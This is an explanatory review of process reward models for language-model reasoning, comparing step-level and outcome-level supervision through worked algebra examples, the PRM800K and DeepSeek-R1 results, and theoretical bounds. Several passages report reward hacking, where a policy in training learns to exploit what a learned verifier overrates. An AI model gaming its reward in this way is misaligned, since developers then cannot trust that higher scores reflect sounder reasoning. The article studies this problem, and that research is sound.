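# Process reward models: what step-by-step supervision costs, how far it can be trusted, and whether it helps train reasoning models and agents

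## What a process reward model is and how its scores are used

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the reasoning a language model writes on the way to an answer. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score, and it learns only from whether the result of each training example was right. Developers use both kinds to choose among several solutions and to supply the reward when they train a language model further. Most of the research concerns mathematics, because final answers are easy to check and most steps are clearly right or wrong. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also lists applications in code, robotics and agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions).

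A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does better on problems that take several steps when it first writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of scoring outcomes with scoring steps, and its terms are still used. The language model is the policy, which produces the next step from the problem and the steps so far. The reward model is a second model, usually also a language model, that scores what the policy writes. A step is whatever unit developers choose to score, usually a line or paragraph of reasoning or one action of an agent. When a rule can check the result, by matching a known answer or running unit tests, developers can use that rule, called a verifiable reward, instead of a reward model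 trained to score outcomes.

Take the equation 3(x − 2) + 4 = 19, whose solution is x = 7, and suppose a policy writes this:

1. We need the x that makes 3(x − 2) + 4 equal to 19.
2. Expand the bracket: 3x − 6 + 4 = 19.
3. Combine the constants: 3x − 10 = 19.
4. Add 10 to both sides: 3x = 29.
5. Divide by 3: x = 29/3.

Step 3 is wrong, since −6 + 4 is −2. An outcome check gives the solution a 0 without showing where it failed. A step check passes steps 1 and 2 and fails step 3. If step 4 were changed to "3x = 21", this second mistake would cancel the first, and the outcome check would give full marks for the correct answer, 7, despite two wrong steps. A wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right is a trace error. Uesato and colleagues measured trace errors separately from wrong answers because an answer key is enough to filter out wrong answers, while bad reasoning behind a right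 answer is much harder to catch.

### Definitions and training

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, write the two models as functions that return probabilities. For a question q and a solution with steps s₁ to sₙ:

ORM: p = p(final answer correct | q, s₁ … sₙ)

PRM: pₜ = p(step t correct | q, s₁ … sₜ)

The PRM's score for step t depends on nothing after step t, so it is available while the solution is still half written.

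Training is ordinary classification. Each step in the training data carries a label yₜ, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the training procedure adjusts the PRM to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σₜ [ yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ) ]

An ORM has the same loss with one term for the whole solution. Only one half of the bracket is nonzero for a given step. If the PRM gives the wrong step 3 a score of 0.9, that step adds −log(0.1), about 2.30, to the loss; a score of 0.1 would add only 0.11. Confident mistakes add far more to the loss than unconfident ones, and over many examples this pushes the scores towards probabilities that match how often steps are correct.

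Labels usually stop at the first error, so steps 4 and 5 of the algebra would get none. Steps after an error are hard to label as correct or incorrect, since 3x = 29 follows validly from step 3 but is false. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), who had people label some 800,000 steps for the PRM800K dataset, gave two other reasons for stopping at the first error. It simplifies comparison with outcome labels, because both kinds of label then give the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one. It also keeps the labelling cost similar to that of outcome labels, since without an answer key the only way to tell that a solution is wrong is to find a mistake in it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, removed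 the steps after the first error from the training data. Uesato and colleagues kept them, but their label means "the steps so far are correct", so every step from the first major mistake onwards counts as incorrect.

The convention suits solutions that go from start to finish without backtracking, but models that write long chains of thought often backtrack. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) defines labels for the steps that follow an error. A step that builds on the mistake counts as wrong, and a step that corrects it or starts a sound new approach counts as right. If the algebra continued with "a fraction looks odd; −6 + 4 is −2, so 3x − 2 = 19", that line would count as right even though it follows an error.

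### Three things a step score can mean

So far a step score has meant that the step is correct. Plenty of models that go by the name PRM measure something else.

One alternative is to score a step by its value, which is the chance that the policy, continuing from that point, reaches the right answer. To estimate it, one samples several continuations to the end of the problem (rollouts) and calculates the fraction that are correct. In an example from Luo and colleagues, two of three rollouts are correct, so the estimate is 0.67. A step label based on such an estimate is called a Monte Carlo label. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM proper, which evaluates the current step, from a value model, which predicts future success. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to predict the final result at every token, so its score partway through a solution is also, in effect, a value estimate.

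The other option is progress, the value after the step minus the value before it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a process reward should measure progress, because a policy may need trivial or repetitive steps, and sometimes wrong ones, to reach an answer.

Suppose a weak policy solves the equation in 40% of attempts from a blank page. With invented but plausible figures, the five steps might look like this:

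| Step | Correct? | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the problem | yes | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2. 3x − 6 + 4 = 19 | yes | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| 3. 3x − 10 = 19 | no | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| 4. 3x = 29 | no label | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 5. x = 29/3 | no label | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The three readings give step 1 different scores. The step is correct, so its correctness score is close to 1. The policy fails more often than it succeeds from there, so the value is 0.40. Restating the problem changed nothing, so progress is zero. Human labels can also mix these readings. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step positive only if it was correct and moved towards the solution, and neutral if it was correct but did not, but they counted neutral steps as positive when scoring.

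Step 3 causes more trouble in practice because it is wrong, yet one rollout in five still reaches the correct answer, perhaps because the policy substitutes 29/3 back in and finds that the equation fails. A common rule counts a step as correct if any rollout from it succeeds. With eight rollouts, each with a 0.20 chance of success, step 3 would be marked correct about 83% of the time. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) handles this case by prompting a language model to read the continuation and mark the step incorrect if the later text had to repair it.

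The progress column adds up to −0.40, which is the final result (0) minus the starting chance (0.40). Progress therefore divides a single outcome among the steps that led to it. Working out which steps caused a success or a failure is called credit assignment, and much of the argument over PRMs is about how best to do it.

Value and progress also depend on which policy generates the rollouts. A very strong policy would recover from the mistake in step 3 nearly every time, so its value would stay near 1 on the first three lines. A very weak policy would have values near 0 throughout. In both cases progress would be near 0 and would barely reflect the mistake. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate "prover" policy of moderate strength relative to the one they want to improve.

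### From step scores to a solution score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which means sampling N solutions to the same problem and keeping the one with the highest score. An ORM gives that score directly. A PRM scores each step, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the step scores into one number, and the choice can change which solution wins. For example, suppose one solution has ten steps, each scored 0.95, and another has three steps scored 0.99, 0.80 and 0.99. Taking the lowest step score favors the first solution (0.95 against 0.80), while multiplying the step scores favors the second (about 0.78 against 0.60).

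| Rule | Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.99, 0.80, 0.99 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 | 0.78 | three steps |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.80 | ten steps |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.93 | ten steps |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.99 | three steps |

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. This is right if the scores are accurate probabilities. Ten steps, each with a separate 5% risk of error, have only a 60% chance of all being correct. But if a PRM outputs 0.95 for any unremarkable line, the product mostly measures the solution's length. Using the minimum score avoids this because it depends only on the most doubtful step, but it treats one doubtful step the same as five equally doubtful ones.

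In two studies, the rule for combining step scores into one score per solution had little effect on how many answers were right. Lightman and colleagues (2023) chose among 1,860 solutions per problem on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Using the product of the step scores got 78.2% right and using the minimum got 77.6%, though they noted that the product slightly disfavours longer solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) also examined which solution each rule chose. It compared the product with the geometric mean, which corrects the product for the number of steps, on sets of 32 solutions scored by a PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team. On 500 grade-school problems, the two rules chose different solutions 121 times, but each got 447 answers right. On 500 MATH problems, they chose different solutions 216 times, with 372 right answers against 369. In these tests, the choice of rule therefore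 matters mainly to people who will read the reasoning as well as the answer.

The larger risk is applying a rule that does not fit what the scores mean. Suppose a flawless solution to the equation has values of 0.40, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00 as the policy closes in on x = 7. The product is 0.23 and the minimum is 0.40, because both rules penalize the solution for early uncertainty that it later resolved. The last score, 1.00, already takes the earlier steps into account. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the last score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, also got their best results from the last score with a Monte Carlo PRM, and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024)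 reports the same split between human and automatic labels. Still, no rule is safe to carry over to a new setting without testing. In *ToolComp* (2025), where the steps were calls to tools such as a search engine, selecting solutions by their maximum step score worked best.

### Guiding a search

Best-of-N generates every solution in full, including the ones that went wrong early. Because a PRM can score an unfinished solution, it can also guide generation. The standard method is beam search, which Setlur and colleagues describe as follows. The search keeps a small set of partial solutions, say two, and samples a few possible next steps from each, say three. The PRM scores the six results, the search keeps the best two, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. On the algebra problem, a good PRM would give the line 3x − 10 = 19 a low score as soon as it appeared, so the search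 would drop it and use the remaining computation to continue from a candidate that reads 3x − 2 = 19.

The results of a search also depend on whether the score measures value, the chance of success from a given point, or progress, the change in that chance after a step. Setlur and colleagues give an example with two partial solutions, one more promising than the other. The next step lowers the more promising one's chance of success by 0.05 and raises the other's by 0.20. A search that ranks by value keeps the solution that got worse, because it started from a better position, and discards the one that was improving. They propose ranking by value and progress together. Search does not always improve results, however. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that choosing step by step gave slightly more wrong answers than ranking complete solutions. Snell and colleagues later found that the best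 method depended heavily on how hard the problem was for the policy.

### Training the policy

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, whereas best-of-N and beam search leave it as it is. The policy writes solutions, a reward model or a rule scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that well-scored text becomes more likely. Most of these algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, reduces to multiplying the direction in which to move the parameters to make a piece of text more likely by a number for how good that text was. The update makes the text more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

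That number is normally an advantage, which measures how much better the text did than a baseline. The raw reward is a poor guide because the policy learns nothing from a reward of 1 on a problem it always solves. Older methods train another large model to predict the baseline. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), avoids this by having the policy answer the same question several times and using the group's average reward as the baseline. Each response's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

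Suppose the policy answers the equation four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question. (The full algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.)

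With an outcome reward, every token in a response receives the same advantage. If the five-step solution above is one of the three wrong responses, the correct expansion in step 2 and the mistake in step 3 both get −0.58. Over thousands of problems, these errors in credit partly average out because correct expansions appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, but the model learns slowly which steps mattered.

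*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that uses step scores. A PRM scores every step in the group, and the algorithm puts those scores on a common scale by the same subtraction and division. Each token's advantage is the sum of the scaled scores from its own step to the end. Suppose the scaled scores for the five steps are +0.5, +0.5, −1.5, −1.0 and −1.0. The advantages are then −2.5, −3.0, −3.5, −2.0 and −1.0. The largest penalty now falls on the third step, which is the wrong one, but the two correct steps before it are still penalized heavily because their sums include the scores of the later steps.

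### Verifiers that output a number and verifiers that write

A verifier is any model that checks solutions, and verifiers come in two forms. A discriminative verifier outputs only a score. Zhang and colleagues built theirs by taking a language model trained for mathematics and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that produces one number at the end of each step. This takes little compute to run, because a single pass over the solution yields all the scores.

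A generative verifier writes out its checking before it gives a verdict. On step 3 it might write that −6 + 4 is −2 while the line has −10, and finish with "no". To get a number from this, Zheng and colleagues' survey gives the usual formula, which compares the model's raw preferences for "yes" and "no" as the next word:

score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

If the preferences are 0 for "yes" and 2 for "no", the score is 0.12. An LLM judge also writes out its judgment, but it is a general-purpose language model prompted to assess the step or the solution, with no training for the job. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, concluded from the literature and their own tests that generative verifiers generally judge better than discriminative ones but take more compute to run and are harder to train.

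### Where researchers disagree

The same survey found that PRMs beat ORMs at ranking finished solutions but not as a source of reward during reinforcement learning. This result is consistent with three views. The first is that judging steps is worth the effort, because a label that locates a mistake is more informative than one that only marks a failure. The second is that rewarding outcomes is enough, because a check on the result is easy to run, hard to dispute, and doesn't require a second model that might be wrong. The third is that step-level credit is useful, but one can infer it from outcomes without step labels.

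Researchers disagree about what step labels cost, what the cheaper labels measure, and how reliably verifiers find errors, both in mathematics and outside it. They also disagree about what to do when a task has no answer to check, and about whether training a policy against step scores improves its reasoning or only raises its scores through reward hacking. Two further disputes are whether step rewards help train agents and whether they make a model's reasoning sounder.

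## The case for judging every step

The main argument for PRMs is that they make credit assignment easier. On a hard problem, most of the solutions a policy writes contain an error, so the label "wrong" adds little information. A verifier trained on such labels must also learn to find where each solution failed. Lightman and colleagues argued that step labels remove this difficulty by locating the first mistake.

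On hard problems, learning where a solution first goes wrong can give far more information than learning only that it is wrong. As a rough calculation, suppose 95 of every 100 solutions to a problem are wrong, and each has ten steps. Learning that a solution is wrong gives −log₂(0.95), or about 0.07 bits of information, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Learning which step holds the first mistake gives log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, if every step is equally likely to hold it. On an easier problem, where half the solutions fail, the label "wrong" gives a full bit, so the advantage of step labels is much smaller.

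### The GPT-4 experiments

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI ran the experiment that most later work on PRMs starts from. They fine-tuned a PRM and an ORM from the base GPT-4 model, which had been trained only to predict the next token. Another GPT-4 model, the generator, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out of training, and the team compared the two verifiers by best-of-N. Their baseline was majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no verifier.

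The PRM's picks were right on 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM led at every sample size, and its lead widened as the sample grew. This matters because a larger sample contains more correct solutions but also more wrong ones that look right. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more samples because it had more chances to pick a wrong solution, while the PRM held steady. On a much harder trigonometry problem, which the generator solved 0.1% of the time, or about twice in 1,860 attempts, the PRM ranked a correct solution first. A majority vote could have done the same only if the wrong answers had almost never agreed with each other.

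The PRM also made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The generator counted five ways to swap balls of the same color and answered 1/6. The correct answer is 1/3, because Bob's bag holds two balls of that color after Alice's move and he could return either one. The PRM did not flag the counting step as wrong.

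Best-of-N is also a limited measure, because it scores a verifier on whether it picks right answers, regardless of how it picks them. Zhang and colleagues found that relying on this test alone shifts PRM development towards checking outcomes. The 78.2% is therefore strong evidence that the PRM could choose among solutions, but weaker evidence that it could find errors.

### The same solutions, labeled three ways

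The GPT-4 comparison did not isolate the effect of step labels versus outcome labels, because the two verifiers were trained on different data. The PRM's training set, PRM800K, held 75,000 solutions, most of them selected because they reached a wrong answer but an earlier PRM had scored them highly. The ORM was trained on a separate set about ten times larger, made up of 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. The larger set favored the ORM, while the selection favored the PRM. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have been no fairer, since only 14% of those solutions reached the right answer, and mixing in random solutions did not improve the ORM. Some of the ORM's labels were also false, because checking only the final answer marks a solution as correct even if its reasoning contains errors.

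To separate these effects, Lightman and colleagues turned to small models whose pretraining had used about 200 times less computation. A small generator wrote up to 200 solutions per problem. Human labels for all of them would have cost too much, so the large PRM stood in for the labelers. The team then trained small verifiers on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

| Label | How the team set it |
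|---|---|
| Step labels | The large PRM judges each step, up to the first error |
| Outcome label from the large PRM | "Correct" only if the large PRM passes every step |
| Outcome label from the answer | "Correct" if the final answer matches |

When each verifier chose among 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data. The one trained on outcome labels from the large PRM came second, and the one trained on answer checks came third.

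The first two rows use the same judge and the same verdicts on whether a solution contains a mistake. Only the step labels also show where the first mistake is, so the gap between these two verifiers measures how much knowing that location helps. The gap between the second and third rows shows how much damage trace errors do. This experiment is the paper's best evidence for the credit-assignment argument. Its weakness is that the labels came from a model, and a small model may imitate another model's step judgments more easily than a person's. The team did not repeat the experiment with human labels.

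The same experiment may explain why Uesato and colleagues had found the two kinds of supervision about equal on grade-school problems. In the small-scale results, a little step supervision matched a lot of outcome supervision, but step supervision performed better as the number of step labels grew.

### Fresh exam questions, and two limits

MATH problems circulate online, so GPT-4's pretraining data may have included some of them. As a check, Lightman and colleagues used questions from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take, and from the AMC 10 and 12 mathematics competitions. All the exams came out after the team assembled the pretraining data. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

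| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every exam and beat the ORM by about 21 questions overall. The ORM scored below simple majority voting on all three AP exams. The AMC result fits the credit-assignment argument poorly. If step labels help most where most solutions fail, the PRM should have gained most on the AMC, the hardest of the four exams, but it led the ORM there by only three or four questions. The AMC set had only 84 questions, so that result could easily be chance.

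The paper left two questions for later evidence to settle. The first is whether its verifiers would work as rewards in reinforcement learning, since the team kept the generator fixed and used the verifiers only to choose among solutions. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement published with the paper, obscured this by crediting the result to a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Supplying a reward differs from selecting a good solution because a policy in training can learn to write whatever the verifier overrates. The second question is how far the results carry beyond mathematics. Chemistry and physics questions are a modest step away from it, and the paper claims no more than that.

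### Why longer solutions should favor step scores

Solutions have grown much longer since 2023, which should strengthen the credit-assignment argument. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) quantifies this in an idealized case, where n policies write n-step solutions. Each policy makes extra errors at a different step, but their final answers look statistically the same. A learner given only final answers has to search for the faulty step, while one given step labels can count errors at each position. The first learner needs more examples, by a factor that grows as n/ln n, which is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The result assumes that no step is redundant. Where that can't be checked, the paper treats outcome labels as equally efficient.

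*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches the more drastic conclusion that, beyond some distance from the end, a step's effect on the outcome is too faint to detect. In its model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one, so that only a fraction η of the signal survives each step. A step k places before the end then leaves a trace of size ηᵏ in the outcome. The paper gives the example of a semiconductor line with 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers. If 85% of the signal survives each stage, final tests can assess about the last 47 stages, and the line needs at least one inspection along the way. At this rate of decay, doubling the number of wafers would extend the reach by only about four stages. Sampling many solutions to the same problem, as GRPO does, has a similar limit, because the samples resemble each other and count as fewer independent ones.

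If later steps undo the effect of an early mistake, failing to find the mistake hardly matters for the answer. This is often the case with models that check their work and backtrack, but less so with proofs, where every step has to hold.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), however, shows that outcome supervision is not inherently harder, statistically, than process supervision, as long as the training data cover the relevant situations well enough. Emadi answers that his setting falls outside this result, because the coverage it requires grows exponentially with the number of steps. Both theorems can be true, and only experiments can show which one applies to the training of a real reasoning model, because that depends on the data.

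*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. The paper also tested the policy on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students. On eight questions, the policy failed in all 32 attempts but reached the right answer at least once when it continued from the correct openings of those attempts. This comparison favors the openings, because 32 continuations from each one could give a question up to about a thousand extra tries. The policy might also have solved some of the eight questions with a thousand fresh attempts.

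The training method uses the PRM only to locate the first error. In a wrong solution, most of the steps before that error earn partial credit, and all later steps earn none. The method beat ordinary GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points on three policies, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks. Two earlier methods, which combined the step information into one number for the whole solution, did worse than GRPO in five of six comparisons. These results suggest that the gain comes from giving credit to the right steps, and that adding a PRM's score to the reward is not enough.

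The case for judging every step depends on finding the right step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several PRMs on ProcessBench, a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a solution. A PRM with large-scale step supervision did best overall, and one trained on inferred labels did very badly. But the first step that looks wrong may not be the source of the error, a distinction central to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026). Suppose a solution treats two overlapping events as if they could never happen together, and several lines later gets a probability of 1.2. A PRM that marks only the 1.2 as wrong will give credit to the assumption that caused it. Later evidence also has to establish how often PRMs do this.

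### Partial credit when every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from the reward when every sampled answer to a question is wrong, and this happens often. In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), two Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters got every sampled answer wrong on 46% and 42% of MATH training problems respectively, and on about 80% of the harder DAPO-MATH problems. After one pass of training, these shares had fallen by only two to six points. Agents have the same problem. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), every attempt failed in 14 of the first 16 groups of attempts at simulated shopping tasks, though the paper's step scores still identified useful actions in failed attempts.

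VeriGate uses the answer check when the attempts include both right and wrong answers. It uses the PRM's step scores to set the advantages only when every attempt is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues report relative improvements over GRPO of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger. Average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger. Most of the smaller model's gain came from a single benchmark, and a corrected version of GRPO with no PRM reached 26.6%.

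The method also uses the PRM where it is least reliable, on hard problems where every attempt fails. The team found that the PRM's scores matched the actual correctness of solutions fairly well on MATH but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores. Partial credit fills a real gap in outcome-only training, but the gains so far are small and could shrink on harder problems unless PRMs improve there.

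### Specialist PRMs

If step labels help in mathematics, they might help more in fields where a solution has several parts that can fail separately. The survey by Zheng and colleagues covers PRMs for program code, database queries, machine translation and medicine. One well-documented example is a PRM for operations research, the use of mathematics to plan things like delivery routes and production. A solution in this field consists of variables, an objective, constraints and code for a solver to run. If one constraint is wrong, the code can still run without errors but return a useless plan.

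Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OR-PRM*, first trained a PRM on existing datasets and got weak results, which they traced to the data. In one dataset, more than 30% of the samples had serious errors in the final answer. They then built their own dataset, keeping only problems whose code ran, whose answer met the constraints and whose formulation GPT-4o judged faithful to the question. They labeled steps with a search based on rollouts, had GPT-4o judge the same steps, and discarded any step on which GPT-4o and the search disagreed. They used this dataset to train a PRM that works as a generative verifier, writing a critique of each part of a solution and correcting the first part it finds wrong.

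Choosing among eight solutions with this PRM raised average accuracy on six benchmarks for every model they tried:

| Model | Without the PRM | Best of eight with the PRM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9% | 42.9% | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.8% | 61.3% | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.6% | 70.3% | 10.7 |
| LLMOPT, a specialist model | 73.6% | 80.5% | 6.9 |

These gains reflect both the PRM and the benefit of having eight attempts. Wang and colleagues separate the two effects on only two of the benchmarks, with the 14-billion-parameter model. On those two, the model alone averaged 34.9%, and choosing among eight solutions with the PRM raised that to 51.0%. A majority vote among eight solutions, after discarding those that returned no valid number, got 49.6%. The vote therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement on these two benchmarks without judging any steps. The 12.5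 points count in favor of step supervision only if a specialist PRM beats that kind of vote by enough to justify the cost of labeling its data and running it.

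## The case for rewarding only the outcome

The view that rewarding outcomes is enough got strong support in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model that it had trained without scoring any steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model was trained and why the team gave up on PRMs. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* that September.

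### How DeepSeek trained R1

The simplest version of the method produced R1-Zero. The team trained a base model directly with GRPO, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and fixed rules assigned two equally weighted rewards, neither of which depended on what the reasoning said. The accuracy reward went to answers that matched the key or to code that passed its tests. The format reward went to responses that put their reasoning between the right markers.

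Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being directly rewarded for either. R1 went through further stages, mainly to make its reasoning readable and its answers more helpful. These stages included fine-tuning on example solutions and learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but the rewards for reasoning tasks remained rule-based. R1 reached 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. It also solved 75% of the questions on AIME 2025, which came out after its training, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the result.

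R1 shows that outcome rewards are enough to train a strong reasoning model. It doesn't show that step rewards would have done worse, because testing that would take a second run with a PRM and the same base model, questions and amount of computation.

### DeepSeek's objections to PRMs

Guo and colleagues tried a PRM early in development, and they give three reasons why it may not ultimately work. One is that a fine-grained step is hard to define in general reasoning. Each line is a natural step in the algebra example, but a paragraph from a long chain of thought might contain a guess, a numerical check of it and a decision to drop it. It is unclear whether that is one step or three, or whether a bad guess that the model immediately rejects should count as an error.

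They also object that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and people cannot label enough steps by hand. The final reward is also hard to predict from a partial response when the reasoning is long, because a model that often revises its work may later contradict what it has written.

Their comparison of training algorithms offers some evidence for this last point. PPO, the older method that GRPO simplifies, uses a value model to predict the final reward from each point in a response. A setting called λ controls how much each update relies on those predictions. At 0.95, a common default, the actual result has a direct weight of less than 1% in the update for a token 100 places before the end, so predictions mostly determine that update. At 1.0, the prediction serves only as a baseline for the actual result. When a 16-billion-parameter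 model was trained on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at 0.95 and nearly matched it at 1.0. This evidence comes from one small model, and the quality of the value model is unknown. A better judge of partial solutions might have improved training rather than harmed it.

The last objection is that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computation and complicates the whole process. This is an argument for rules over learned models, since a policy can also exploit an ORM. The team accordingly used neither kind of learned reward for reasoning tasks. Even for general helpfulness, where they had no rule to use, they limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer training with them could lead to hacking. Experiments that train against step scores can test whether hacking is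 inevitable.

Guo and colleagues write that PRMs are good at reranking a model's responses and guiding a search, and that their own failures do not show that the approach cannot work. They found the benefits limited compared with the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning, but they published no figures for their PRM runs. During peer review, the team added technical detail, including about the training data, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. They did not add a comparison of accuracy with and without the PRM. DeepSeek had published a version of GRPO with step scores in 2024, so the team had experience with the method and some reason to want it to succeed. That makes their verdict more credible, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the problem was with PRMs in general or only with the one they used.

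### What outcome data can teach in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the gap in usable information between outcomes and step labels is smaller than it looks, which would make R1's success less surprising. They consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded attempts, each H steps long. Every step has a true reward, and these add up to the attempt's total. The learner gets each step's reward under process supervision but only the total under outcome supervision.

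A learner that sees only the total reward for each attempt can fit a model that assigns a reward to each step, so that the step rewards add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. It can then use this model to fill in the missing step rewards on a second batch of attempts and run any algorithm designed for step rewards.

Even when the sums match, an error of +0.3 on one step could hide an error of −0.3 on another. The proof deals with such errors by using the fact that different attempts pass through the same states. Suppose two openings lead to the same intermediate state, two endings are possible from there, and the data contain all four combinations. If the errors cancel in all four, the model must make the same error on both openings and the opposite error on both endings. Every route through that state then gets the right total, so the learner can rank the routes correctly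 even if its reward for each step is wrong.

The theorem bounds the error in the estimated total reward of any new policy, up to a constant factor:

error ≲ H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward models, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a fixed error, the number of attempts in the bound grows with H³, so going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies it by 1,000. The claim that outcome data is no harder to learn from "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps therefore allows a large practical difference, though the number actually needed may be lower because this is an upper bound.

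C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a step in a given situation and how often the recorded data contain that step. For example, suppose the recorded attempts choose randomly between left and right 20 times in a row, while the new policy always goes left. Half the data go left at each choice, so C is 2, but only about one attempt in a million goes left all 20 times. The theorem is significant because its bound depends on the per-step ratio of 2 rather than the full-sequence ratio of about a million.

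That saving requires situations to recur, so that the twentieth choice looks the same however the learner reached it. For a language model, the situation is usually defined as all the text so far, so it never recurs once two texts have diverged. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a vocabulary of V tokens gives V^H possible texts of length H. If the situation is the whole text, C in the example rises to about a million. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that for language models at the token level, covering steps is essentially as demanding as covering whole attempts. Emadi's objection rests on the same point. A model may still treat equivalent texts alike, such as two derivations that both arrive at 3x − 2 = 19. If so, real coverage is better than the count suggests, but the theorem does not establish that.

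The theorem's step rewards also differ from the labels in a dataset like PRM800K. In the theorem, step rewards are parts of the total, so the only information they add is how the total is divided among steps. Human labels can also mark trace errors, such as the two canceling mistakes in the algebra example, which no amount of outcome data would reveal. The theorem covers only learning to get high totals, which doesn't require reasoning without trace errors.

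It also leaves out computation, assuming that the learner can find the best-fitting reward model and has a good algorithm for using it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie infer that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. Developers have to use current algorithms, though, so step labels could still be worth buying.

The theorem also leaves out exploration, since it assumes fixed data, while a policy in reinforcement learning generates its own. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to that case, with mixed results. Outcome feedback remains efficient if some single mix of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do. But they also construct a two-step problem in which the number of attempts a learner needs grows exponentially with d, the number of dimensions in the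 reward function, if it sees only outcomes, and only with about d² if it sees step rewards. Outcome data can therefore be nearly as good as step data once someone has collected the right attempts, but far worse for deciding which attempts to collect.

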